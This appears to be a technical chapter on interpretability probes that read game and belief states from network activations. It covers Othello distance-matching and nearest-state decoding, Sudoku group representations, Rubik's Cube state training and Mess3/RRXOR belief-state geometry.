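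To define distances between Othello boards, write each board s as a list φ(s) of 192 numbers, three per square. The three numbers stand for empty, mine and theirs. The number for the correct label is 1 and the other two are 0, which is known as a one-hot encoding. If two boards differ on a square, two of its three numbers differ by 1, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared distance. Squares on which the boards agree add nothing. So for boards s and t that differ in k squares (k now counts squares, not the rows of B),

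‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖² = 2k

A distance-matching probe for boards is a matrix B for which ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² is close to 2k for every pair of positions. The two positions may come from different games, whereas Hewitt and Manning compared only words in the same sentence. The 1,160,000 positions that Cao and colleagues collected would form about 670 billion pairs, so an experimenter would have to fit B to a sample of them. Two random positions usually differ in dozens of squares, so a good fit on random pairs would be little evidence that the probe can detect a change to a single disc. The sample should therefore include many pairs that differ in only a few squares.

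Some distances between boards depend on whether discs are labelled black and white or mine and theirs. Black's opening move adds a disc and flips one of White's, so with black and white labels two squares change, giving a squared distance of 4. With mine and theirs, four squares change, giving a squared distance of 8. These are the square with the new disc and the squares with the three discs that did not flip, whose labels change because it is now White's turn. The flipped disc keeps its label because it was "theirs" for Black and is now "theirs" for White. When the same player is to move in both positions, the two labelling schemes give identical distances, because swapping the colour names on both boards does not change which squares differ. Testing which scheme the activations follow therefore requires pairs with different players to move.

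An exact linear probe guarantees matching distances. Suppose Wh + b = φ(s) for every activation h and its board s. Subtracting this equation for one position from the same equation for another cancels b:

W(hᵢ − hⱼ) = φ(sᵢ) − φ(sⱼ)

The right-hand side has squared length 2k, so B = W matches every distance.

An exact probe is much harder to find than an accurate one. To be accurate, a softmax probe only has to give the correct label the highest score, so scores of 4, 1 and 0 are as good as 9, 2 and 1, but an exact probe has to output 1, 0 and 0. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* notes that adding the same vector to all of a softmax probe's directions doesn't change its predictions. For work with distances, it is better to fit W and b by least squares, which minimizes the average of ‖Wh + b − φ(s)‖².

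A probe can be accurate with fewer dimensions than it needs to match every distance exactly. One-hot Othello boards vary in 124 dimensions, and matching every distance takes all of them. Each of the 60 outer squares contributes two, because its three numbers always add up to 1, and each of the four central squares contributes one, because it is also never empty. The tensor product probe, which treats square and colour as separate factors, reaches about 99% accuracy with 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, which multiply to 104.

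The chess networks that Karvonen probed have 512-dimensional activations, but one-hot chess boards vary in 734 dimensions, so no linear map from the activations can match all the distances between boards exactly. The 734 dimensions are 12 for each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand and 10 for each of the other 16, minus 2 because each side always has exactly one king. Karvonen's linear probe still classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

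The tensor product probe also suggests how the distances could be uneven. A tensor product representation encodes a board by taking the tensor product of each square's vector and the vector for its colour, then adding the results. In 52 dimensions, 64 square vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose two of them have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. If both squares change from mine to theirs, the squared distance between the old and new boards is 1.5 times what it would be if the two vectors were at right angles. If one square changes from mine to theirs and the other from theirs to mine, it is half what it would be at right angles.

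Training doesn't require even spacing either. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that an encoding allows the lowest possible prediction loss exactly when it merges only states that lead to the same next-token predictions in the training contexts. This condition restricts which states the encoding can merge, but not the distances between the states it keeps separate. A network could therefore encode the whole board and reach the lowest possible loss even if a distance-matching probe fitted poorly.

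### Matching distances without naming the boards

If B matches every distance, so does QB for any rotation or reflection Q, because these leave lengths unchanged. Apart from shifting all the points together, this is the only freedom left. To see why, write xᵢ for the projected activation of position i and dᵢⱼ for the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ, and measure everything from one reference point x₀. The distances then determine every dot product:

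(xᵢ − x₀)·(xⱼ − x₀) = ½(dᵢ₀² + dⱼ₀² − dᵢⱼ²)

If two sets of points have the same pairwise distances, they also have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation or reflection, combined with a shift, maps one set onto the other.

This freedom matters because very different sets of boards can have the same pairwise distances. The distances don't change if we swap mine and theirs on every board, turn every board by 90 degrees, or exchange C4 and F6 throughout. To identify a board, an experimenter therefore needs reference activations whose true boards are known. The experimenter projects these activations, finds the rotation, reflection and shift that best line them up with their one-hot boards, and applies the same transformation to new activations. Determining the transformation in all 124 dimensions takes at least 125 reference boards. *MetaOthello* uses the same kind of alignment, without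 the shift, to compare probe directions for different versions of the rules.

Syntax probes have a similar limitation, because distances show which words are linked but not which word depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore fitted a second probe, in which the squared length of a projected activation matches the word's depth in the tree. For BERT-large, this probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the structural probe to also recover the type and direction of each link.

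Once an exact distance-matching probe has its reference states, it becomes an ordinary linear probe. If Bh = Qφ(s) + t for every position, then φ(s) = Qᵀ(Bh − t), which is an affine function of h. So when the fit is exact, both methods recover φ(s), and least squares is simpler. Distance matching is more useful for states that have distances but no shared coordinates. Syntax trees are an example, because the third word of one sentence has no counterpart in another. Boards already have shared coordinates, since C4 is the same square in every game.

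### Choosing the nearest board

Nearest-state decoding takes the output of a linear probe and picks the closest board from a list C of candidates:

ŝ = argmin over s in C of ‖Wh + b − φ(s)‖

Nearest-state accuracy is the share of cases in which the chosen board is the true one.

If C contains every combination of labels, about 3.4 × 10³⁰ boards, nearest-state decoding gives the same answer as choosing the best label for each square. To prove this, write y for the probe's output Wh + b, y_q for its three numbers for square q, and y_q(s_q) for the number it gives to the label that board s has there. Since φ(s) has a single 1 on each square,

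‖y − φ(s)‖² = Σ_q [‖y_q‖² + 1 − 2y_q(s_q)]

Only the last term depends on s, so the nearest board is the one with the largest total of y_q(s_q). When the list contains every combination of labels, each square's label can be chosen independently, so the total is largest when each square has its highest-scoring label. The decoder then returns the same board as the probe, and nearest-state accuracy equals whole-board accuracy.

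Limiting the decoder's list of candidates to boards the rules allow can change which board it chooses. Suppose a board has three squares, each 0 or 1, and the rules allow only 000 and 111. If the probe outputs 001, the decoder chooses 000, because 001 differs from 000 in one square and from 111 in two. If the true board is 000, the decoder has corrected the probe's error using information about the rules that was not in the probe's output.

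The table below assumes that errors are independent and that the decoder receives the probe's best label for each square.

| Accuracy on each square | All three squares right | Correct choice between 000 and 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

In the first row, the probe performs at chance, but the decoder still picks the right board half the time because the list has only two entries. In the last row, using the list raises accuracy from 72.9% to 97.2% without any change to the network or the probe. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to recover a message from a noisy signal.

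The effect grows with the distance between candidates. A probe that gets 75% of Othello squares right, with independent errors, would get a whole board right about once in 100 million positions. If the decoder only has to choose between the true board and one that differs in 30 squares, it can choose wrongly only if the probe is wrong on at least 15 of those 30, so it is right at least 99.7% of the time. If the other board differs in only one square, the decoder's accuracy can be as low as 75%.

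A probe can also pick the right board from a list using much less information than the full board. Suppose the candidates are all the positions from a single Othello game. Each move adds one disc, so every board on the list has a different number of discs. A probe that read only which squares are occupied, and not the colours of the discs, would pick the right board every time. Occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so this perfect score would be no evidence that the network had computed any flips.

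Hewitt and Manning's decoder has this kind of restriction because it always outputs a minimum spanning tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that five words allow only 125 trees, compared with just over a billion when links have directions and grammatical labels. Each tree links 4 of the 10 possible pairs of words, so picking one of the 125 at random recovers 40% of the true links on average. For 20 words, a random tree recovers 10%.

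Even when the list contains every legal board, the decoder can repair only errors that make the board illegal. In chess, a missing king is one such error, but an extra pawn often leaves a legal position. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* describes the same problem in a program that reads boards from pictures. The program applies constraints to the pieces it detects, but extra pawns that satisfy them are a notable source of its remaining mistakes. Scores for complete boards are also hard to compare when one decoder starts with more information. Chesscog, an older program, gets 93.86% of boards right and the R-CNN program gets 76.61%, but Chesscog receives the board's orientation as an input, while the R-CNN program has to work it out.

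### Reporting a nearest-state score

A nearest-state score means little without the candidate list and the chance accuracy, which is 1/N for N equally likely candidates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports scores relative to chance for models that track a variable through a Python program. When the model's own answer was wrong, a probe recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline, where K is the number of candidate values present. Reports should give K with the multiple, because six times chance is 60% with ten candidates and 6% with a hundred. When some candidates are more common than others, or differ in their number of discs, a decoder can beat 1/N without any information about disc colours. A better baseline would then choose the most common candidate with the right number of discs.

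The list should also include boards that differ from the true one on a single square. Othello has 128 of these, counting impossible boards, because each of the 64 squares has two wrong labels. The true board is nearer to the probe's output than one of these alternatives exactly when the correct label outscores the wrong one on the square where the two boards differ. The true board is therefore the nearest of the 129 exactly when the probe labels every square correctly. This makes nearest-state accuracy on this list equal to whole-board accuracy, so the list is as hard as the complete list of 3.4 × 10³⁰ boards.

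The decoder must use only each board's distance to the probe's output. If it could compare the listed boards with each other, it could identify the true board without the probe, because only the true board is within one square of all the others. Removing the impossible boards would also remove many of the alternatives that are hardest to distinguish from the true board. Reachable boards with the same occupied squares as the true board but different colours are useful additions, because occupancy alone can't separate them from it.

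Researchers should also report whole-board accuracy without any restriction, which shows how well the probe does before the decoder applies the rules. Square accuracy can't replace this figure, because Cao and colleagues' 99.37% is consistent with whole-board accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 99%. Nearest-state accuracy could be close to 100% across that whole range if the listed boards differ widely.

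The score also depends on what counts as part of the state. A one-hot encoding of the squares puts two chess positions at distance zero if they have the same pieces on the same squares, even if their castling rights differ. Walker and Lyons score these components of their networks' output separately. On random games, one of their transformers got all 64 squares right in 81.25% of positions and the complete state, including move counters, in 72.93%. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, did better on the squares (87.44%) but worse on the complete state (61.19%), mainly because of the counters.

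The last control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network and run the same decoder on the same list. Linear probes on untrained networks get more than 70% of squares right, and the example with 30 differing squares shows that this can be enough for an almost perfect nearest-state score. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores can be evidence of what training added.

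### Centroids in activation space

Nearest-centroid decoding doesn't use the fitted map W. It averages each state's training activations to get a centroid, μ, and decodes a new activation h as the state whose centroid is closest. The boundary between any two states a and b is linear, because ‖h‖² cancels when comparing ‖h − μ_a‖² with ‖h − μ_b‖². The method is therefore a kind of linear probe whose directions come only from the averages. Everything else that varies in the activation, such as the latest move, adds noise to the distances, whereas a fitted probe can learn to ignore it.

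Raw distances can therefore miss information that another probe finds. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict rows of binary cells that change according to a fixed rule, and withheld one entry of the rule from direct training. In six networks that had recovered the missing entry, random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) decoded the right value from single activations 94% to 100% of the time. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour method, which takes a vote among the closest stored activations, ranged from 0% to 100%. This method compares activations with neighbours rather than centroids, but both approaches use distances that are not fitted to the task.

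The comparison can also show that a seemingly good linear fit is too imprecise to identify the exact state. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered without written reasoning, a linear regression on its activation at the end of each record explained 91% of the variance in the running count, but nearest-centroid decoding identified the exact count only 46% of the time.

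The two figures are compatible. If totals from 1 to 10 were equally common, the unexplained 9% would leave a typical error of about 0.7. A normally distributed error of that size exceeds 0.5 about half the time, so rounding to the nearest whole number would often give a neighbouring count. On the same inputs, nearest-centroid accuracy was 46% for activations in the prompt and 98% for activations in the reasoning the model wrote out.

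Othello has too many possible boards for this method to work on whole boards. A centroid requires training examples of the same board, and after the opening most positions in random games are new. The candidates would all be boards from the training games, so the true board would usually not be among them. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) avoids the same combinatorial explosion in a robot-control model by predicting each fact separately, such as whether a bowl is on a plate.

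The equivalent for Othello is three centroids per square, for empty, mine and theirs. These are easy to compute, but they reflect the stage of the game as well as the state of the square. Activations with C4 empty come mostly from early positions and those with a disc on C4 mostly from later ones, so the direction from the empty centroid to either disc centroid partly encodes the move number. Comparing only positions with the same number of moves would remove most of this effect.

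## Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Othello squares: choosing what to probe for

A probe can only find the variable that its labels describe. On Othello-GPT, linear probes did poorly until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs". In a network trained on Sudoku, linear probes for the digit in each cell level off at 80% accuracy, but probes trained on the same activations to predict which digits each row, column and box contains make no errors.

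### What the Sudoku network sees and predicts

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9×9 grid with digits, called clues, in some of its cells. The solver fills the other cells so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight blocks and 576-dimensional activations on 2.7 million worked solutions. The vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell, such as "5 in row 1, column 1". Each sequence lists the clues, an end-of-clues marker, and then a solving program's placements in the order it made them. The program guesses only when no digit is forced, and other markers show where a guess starts or fails. The network learns to predict every token after the clues, and it solves 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

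The order of the placements in the training data strongly affects how many puzzles a network solves. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained to fill cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of puzzles, while one trained on a solver's order solved 87.2%.

An Othello move list doesn't record which discs are flipped, but in Sudoku every clue has its own token. The contents of the filled cells are therefore a linear function of the input at the marker that ends the clues, and one might expect them to be the easiest thing to read from the activation there.

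### Three sets of probes on the same activations

Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted their probes to the activations at that marker, using 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing. "Group" below means any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

| Question | Probes | What counts as correct | Result by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81, with nine labels each | The right digit | Peaks at 80% after block 4, then level through block 7 |
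| If this cell is empty, is this digit a candidate? | 729, yes or no | All nine answers for a cell | 100% after blocks 4 to 6, much worse after block 8 |
| Is this digit present in this group? | 243, yes or no | All 27 answers for a digit | 100% in the middle blocks, with no drop after block 8 |

A candidate is a digit that does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. The probes for cell contents have no label for "empty", so they presumably apply only to cells with a clue. Their scoring rule is also the easiest, since it requires one right answer per cell instead of the nine required for the candidate probes.

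Shah and colleagues had already looked for candidates in 2024, without fitting a probe. They made their network choose a digit for a given empty cell and took its k highest-scoring digits, where k was the length of the solver's candidate list. The two lists overlapped by 93.2% when 35 cells were filled and by 99.4% when 75 were. These figures are somewhat inflated, because k came from the solver and only puzzles that the network solved correctly counted. Near the end of a puzzle, most lists contain a single digit, so the overlap there mainly shows that the network fills the cell correctly.

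### Why candidates follow from the groups and contents do not

Take a digit and a cell. Let x_row be 1 if the digit is present in the cell's row and 0 if not, and define x_col and x_box in the same way. The digit is a candidate exactly when all three are 0, so consider the score

½ − x_row − x_col − x_box

This is ½ for a candidate and −½ or less for any other digit. If an activation encodes the 243 group facts linearly, a linear probe can therefore identify every candidate. (Kniazev and Fijalkow's explanation says at one point that a digit "absent" from a group cannot be a candidate, but the argument requires "present".)

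The 243 facts about which digits are present in each row, column and box do not determine what the cells contain. Suppose one grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, and another has them in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. In both grids, 5 is present in rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes. If the grids are otherwise the same, all 243 facts are the same for both, so no probe could distinguish the grids using only those facts.

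Group facts are still enough to guess a cell's contents well, because a clue's digit is present in all three of its cell's groups and few other digits are. A linear probe can pick the digit with the largest x_row + x_col + x_box. If a puzzle has 25 randomly placed clues, each cell other than the probed one has a 0.3 chance of holding a clue. For another digit to be present in all three groups, either two or three particular cells must hold clues, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance is therefore about ½(0.3² + 0.3³), or 6%. With eight such digits and ties broken at random, the probe would be right about 80% of the time. This matches the accuracy Kniazev and Fijalkow measured, but the estimate depends on the number of clues and would be 69% with 31. So the result for cell contents is roughly what we would expect if the activation encoded nothing about which digit is where beyond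 the group facts.

The network must encode something else, because the group facts don't determine which cells are empty. In the example with the 5s, row 1, column 1 is filled in one grid and empty in the other. A network with only the group facts would sometimes place a digit in a cell that already has one.

Encoding groups also takes fewer dimensions than encoding cells. The contents of the 81 cells vary in 729 dimensions, more than the activation has. Each digit appears in equally many rows, columns and boxes, which leaves 25 independent group facts for each of the 9 digits, so the group facts vary in at most 225 dimensions.

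### What the probe directions look like

The candidate probes give further evidence that the network encodes groups. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the directions of probes for the same digit in different cells. If each direction is the negative sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box, then the cosine between two directions equals the number of groups the two cells share, divided by three.

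Suppose instead that the network gave every placement its own perpendicular direction. A candidate probe would then have to add up the 21 cells in its row, column and box, and the cosine between two probes would be the fraction of those cells they share. The table compares both predictions with the measurements after block 6.

| Relation between the two cells | Measured cosine | If the network encodes groups | If it encodes separate cells |
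|---|---|---|---|
| Share a box and a row or column | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Share one group | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Share no group, but their boxes are in line | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Share no group, and their boxes are not in line | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

The measurements are close to the prediction for groups in every row, and the third row separates the two accounts most clearly. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no untrained-model baseline, but a network that only passed on its input would be unlikely to produce this pattern or to make groups more readable than cells.

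They also applied the group probes to later points in the solutions without refitting them. Exact-match accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled, but the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random "present" case scores higher than a random "absent" one, stayed at about 1.0 for blocks 4 to 7. The directions still separated the two cases, and only the thresholds were wrong. Most digits are absent from most groups at the start of a puzzle and present at the end, so a threshold fitted at the start doesn't work later.

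### Does the network use the group facts?

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions in which the network was about to place a digit in a cell. They edited the activation along three probe directions, one each for that digit in the cell's row, column and box. They set the component along each direction to the value it has one step later, when the digit is in place. The score of the planned placement, which averaged 16.8 before the edit, should then fall. It fell by up to 24.8, and the network's first choice changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer.

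This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the edit already lowered the score by 14.0 at the earliest layer tested, where the network has not yet built its representation of the groups. The edit may also lower the score directly, without later computation. The vectors that turn the final activation into scores are similar for placements that share a digit and a group, so the probe directions may partly point along the output vector of the planned placement. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions. It would also help to know whether the edit made the same digit less likely elsewhere in the row, column and box, as it should.

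Their experiments on individual parts of the network have better controls. Some attention heads in the middle blocks read mostly from particular groups (rows, columns or boxes). When the researchers replaced one head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in that head's groups rose by 0.94 to 1.69, depending on the head, while those in other groups of the same kind fell by 0.11 to 0.22.

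The last block contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3, which favours the correct digit because it already has the highest score of the nine. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for one cell cut the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and slightly raised the score of the other cell's digit. So the network does use information about individual cells in its last block, when it chooses where to play.

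A different Sudoku network shows why an edit needs a random control. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a recurrent network that takes in the whole grid and revises its answer over 16 steps. It keeps separate activation vectors for every cell. After the first step, a linear probe on a cell's vector identified the cell's digit, or that the cell was blank, 98.5% of the time. This is expected because each vector receives its own cell's clue directly, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has to fit the whole grid into one vector.

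After the last step, other probes were about 88% accurate at identifying whether a cell's digit broke a rule. A probe for whether the digit was correct scored 82.5%, but the network filled 81.8% of cells correctly in a larger sample, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well.

When Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe directions from the activations, the network's accuracy barely changed, and removing random directions had a similar effect. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at the last step cut cell accuracy by 26 percentage points, so the state matters, but there is no sign that the network depends on the probe directions in particular. The network could also recompute rule violations from the digits at each step, in which case deleting the result once would have little effect.

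### Squares and colours as separate factors

The usual Othello probe learns 192 unrelated directions, one for each label on each square. The tensor product probe from *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* builds all of them from shared parts. It learns a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each label (empty, mine or theirs) and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix. The score for label c on square s is

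r_sᵀ M(h) f_c

For a fixed square and label, the probe is still a linear function of h, so it amounts to 192 linear directions, each with a square part and a colour part. The version with 52 numbers per square and two per label matches the ordinary probe's accuracy with 42% fewer weights.

The restriction disappears when the square vectors have 64 dimensions, because each square can have its own dimension. The factored probe is then equivalent to the ordinary one, so a close match between their directions can be evidence about the network only when the square vectors have fewer than 64 dimensions.

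To check whether any compression would work as well, the researchers reduced the ordinary probe's weight matrix to its 80 strongest components, which takes about as many weights as the factored probe. Accuracy dropped to 85%, and it took 120 components to get back to 99%. This comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because they trained it in compressed form but only truncated the ordinary probe after training. The factored probe also reads up to 104 dimensions of the activation, compared with 80 for the truncated one.

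The square vectors have a geometry that resembles the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are its neighbours on the board. This geometry could come from the network, but it could also come from the design of the probe or from the games, since nearby squares often hold related colours and a compressed probe can save space by giving them similar vectors. Two baselines help to separate these explanations:

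- **Random boards.** The researchers trained the same kind of probe on boards with the colour of each square drawn independently. Any geometry must then come from the probe.
- **Random codes.** They used realistic boards but replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its colour. Any geometry must then come from the probe or from patterns in the games.

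Both baseline probes label 99% of squares correctly on their own data, so accuracy cannot distinguish them from the real probe. The researchers instead measured how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors depends on how many rows and columns apart the squares are. This share was 0.54 for Othello-GPT, 0.24 for random codes and 0.03 for random boards.

The last figure is what chance would give. The prediction for each pair is the average over all pairs with the same row and column gaps. With 63 combinations of gaps and 2,016 pairs, pure noise would score about 62/2,015, or 0.03. The probe's design therefore contributes almost nothing by itself. Patterns in the games account for some of the geometry, and the rest seems to come from the network's activations.

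Editing the board through the factored probe reduced the number of errors in the predicted moves to nearly zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. But they tuned the edit strength separately for each position, and edits with ordinary probe directions also worked. The edits therefore don't show that the network treats squares and colours as separate parts, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* explicitly does not claim this.

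### Rubik's Cube: training on the state

Researchers can also explicitly train a network to predict the state. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, did this with transformers that solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. The input gives the colours of all 24 or 54 squares of a scrambled cube, followed by the moves of a shortest solution, but not the states between moves. To read those states, they fitted a linear probe for each square at each layer and step, with one label for each of the six colours.

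The Rubik's Cube probes were trained only on the colours of squares, although a turn moves whole pieces. A target such as the identity and orientation of the piece in each corner would be closer to the rules. The choice probably matters less than in Sudoku, because a piece and its orientation determine the colours of its squares, and only that piece in that orientation matches all of those colours. Linear scores are enough to recover either description from the other.

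Some of the networks learned only to predict moves. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square, either in an earlier stage with random moves or jointly with the solution moves. Gupta and colleagues attached a linear classifier for each square to the network's last activation, in effect training the network to suit a linear probe. Researchers have also trained chess networks jointly with probes. Because this training aims for high probe accuracy, achieving it is not evidence that the network would have learned the representation without it.

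In one series of experiments on the small cube, average probe accuracy was 39% without state training and 75% after five passes over an eighth of the available state data. On the large cube, it was 56% without state training. This figure may be higher partly because each turn changes a smaller share of the large cube, leaving 34 of its 54 squares in place, compared with 12 of 24 on the small cube. Early in a solution, a probe could get many squares right from the starting colours alone.

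Gupta and colleagues also edited the activations to encode a different cube that called for different moves. Networks with state training switched to a good move for the new cube more often, and the researchers take this as a sign that these networks rely more on the encoded state. But the edits used each network's own probes, so the difference may instead come from more accurate probes making better edits.

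State training clearly helped the networks solve cubes. The table shows the percentage of large cubes that they solved within three moves of the shortest solution. In the last column, the second half of the data was used for reinforcement learning, in which a network makes several attempts at each cube and training favours the successful ones.

| Training | First half of the data | Both halves | First half, then reinforcement learning |
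|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| States and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Joint training is the cleaner comparison with training on moves only, because it uses the same cubes and solutions and adds only the state labels, whereas training on states first also gives the network extra data. But the best method depends on the measure. On the small cube, after reinforcement learning, 18.8% of solutions were as short as possible when the network had trained on states first, compared with 10.4% for joint training and 8.0% for moves only.

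Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each cube size, varying only the amount of state training. The correlation between probe accuracy and the later gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 on the small cube and 0.35 on the large one. The correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when they left out the networks with the lowest probe accuracy.

That exclusion matters most for the large cube, where the excluded networks gained 5.6 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the 6.0 points gained by the group with the best probe scores. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excluded networks' gain to their low starting accuracy, which left more room to improve. We can't conclude from even the stronger correlations that a more readable state caused the larger gains, since more state training could also have improved other parts of the network.

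More state training is also not always better. When a fixed amount of data was split between state training and move training, the longest runs solved the most cubes with about an eighth of the data used for state training. With a larger share, accuracy fell because too little data remained for learning which moves to make.

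## Hidden Markov processes and poker: when the history leaves the state uncertain

A list of Othello moves determines the board, so a probe has one right answer. Other histories are compatible with several states. A poker player, for example, sees the betting but not the opponents' cards, and can at best work out how likely each set of cards is. The natural target for a probe is then the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states.

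### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state, and an observer sees only the tokens.

One such process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

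At the start, all three states are equally likely. If the first letter is A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the observer updates as follows:

1. Allow for a possible move. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two get 0.11375 each.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance of a B in that state. This gives 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579, 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967 and 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085.
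3. Divide by the total, 0.1632, to get (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

In matrix form, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief state as a row of numbers, T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from state i to state j while emitting token x, and **1** is a column of ones. After AB, state 2 is the most likely, but only at 59%. A longer history never makes the observer certain, because the state can change at any step.

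### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, gave the first demonstration that a transformer encodes such beliefs. They trained a network with four blocks and 64-dimensional activations to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences, using inputs of up to ten letters. The network never received the hidden states. They then ran every possible input through it, computed the exact belief state b for each, and fitted

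b ≈ Wa + c

by least squares, where a is the activation after the last block. This is a linear probe whose targets are probabilities instead of labels.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy shifted towards one corner, and each further letter does the same to those copies. The probe's outputs reproduced this fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

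The fractal itself is not additional evidence. Any accurate linear encoding of the beliefs has to reproduce it, because that is the shape the beliefs have. What matters is how accurate the regression is and whether it could have been accurate without help from training. Shai and colleagues ran three controls:

- **Shuffled targets.** They assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs at random. The regression then placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so it cannot draw a fractal from arbitrary data.
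- **Earlier checkpoints.** They repeated the fit at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually and the error fell, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the final result.
- **Held-out inputs.** They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, with a similar error.

The shuffled control is the weakest of the three for this purpose. Shuffling destroys every relation between letters and beliefs, so the control can't show whether the regression computed the beliefs from traces of the letters. The checkpoints are a better test of that.

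### Tracking the state or predicting the next token

A more basic problem with Mess3 is that finding the beliefs in a network's last layer may show only that the network encodes its next-letter predictions, which it has to do because it was trained to make them. If b is the probability of a state, the next letter is that state's own letter with probability 1/3 + 0.659(b − 1/3). The triangle of next-letter predictions is therefore the triangle of beliefs shrunk to 66% of its size.

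Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. Suppose the observer knows where each group of three begins. After a first bit of 0, the next two bits must be 00 or 11, and after a first bit of 1, they must be 01 or 10. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so the next-token predictions are identical, but the predictions for the next two bits together differ.

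RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states. The regression did not recover them from any single layer, including the last, but it did when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all layers. This fits the theory, because the last layer only has to contain what is needed to predict the next token and can drop everything else.

They then compared distances, which a distance-matching probe fits directly. For each pair of belief states, they measured how far apart the regression had placed them, how far apart the true beliefs were, and how far apart the true next-token predictions were. For example, "first bit was 0" and "first bit was 1" are √2 apart as beliefs but 0 apart as predictions. The regression's distances matched the distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.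 For Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match because one triangle is a scaled copy of the other.

The 0.95 depends on the regression, because any accurate linear map to the beliefs preserves their distances. The existence of an accurate map is the informative result. If the activations had held only next-token predictions, no map could have separated two beliefs with the same prediction.

The joined vector also gives the regression several times as many numbers, so it might have constructed the beliefs from other information. But the regression's error on RRXOR fell as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that the network learned much of what the regression used during training. A linear encoding was not inevitable either, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without one.

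### Scoring a distribution

Nearest-state accuracy is misleading here because even a perfect probe often names the wrong state. After AB in Mess3, state 2 is the most likely under the exact belief state, but the process is in another state 41% of the time. Accuracy should therefore be compared with a ceiling, the score of an observer who has the exact beliefs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X probed small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states. The probe named the true state 55.1% of the time, just below the ceiling of 55.7%.

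Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, shows a larger gap. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, switching at random. A probe on a second model trained only on that text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the first model's probabilities.

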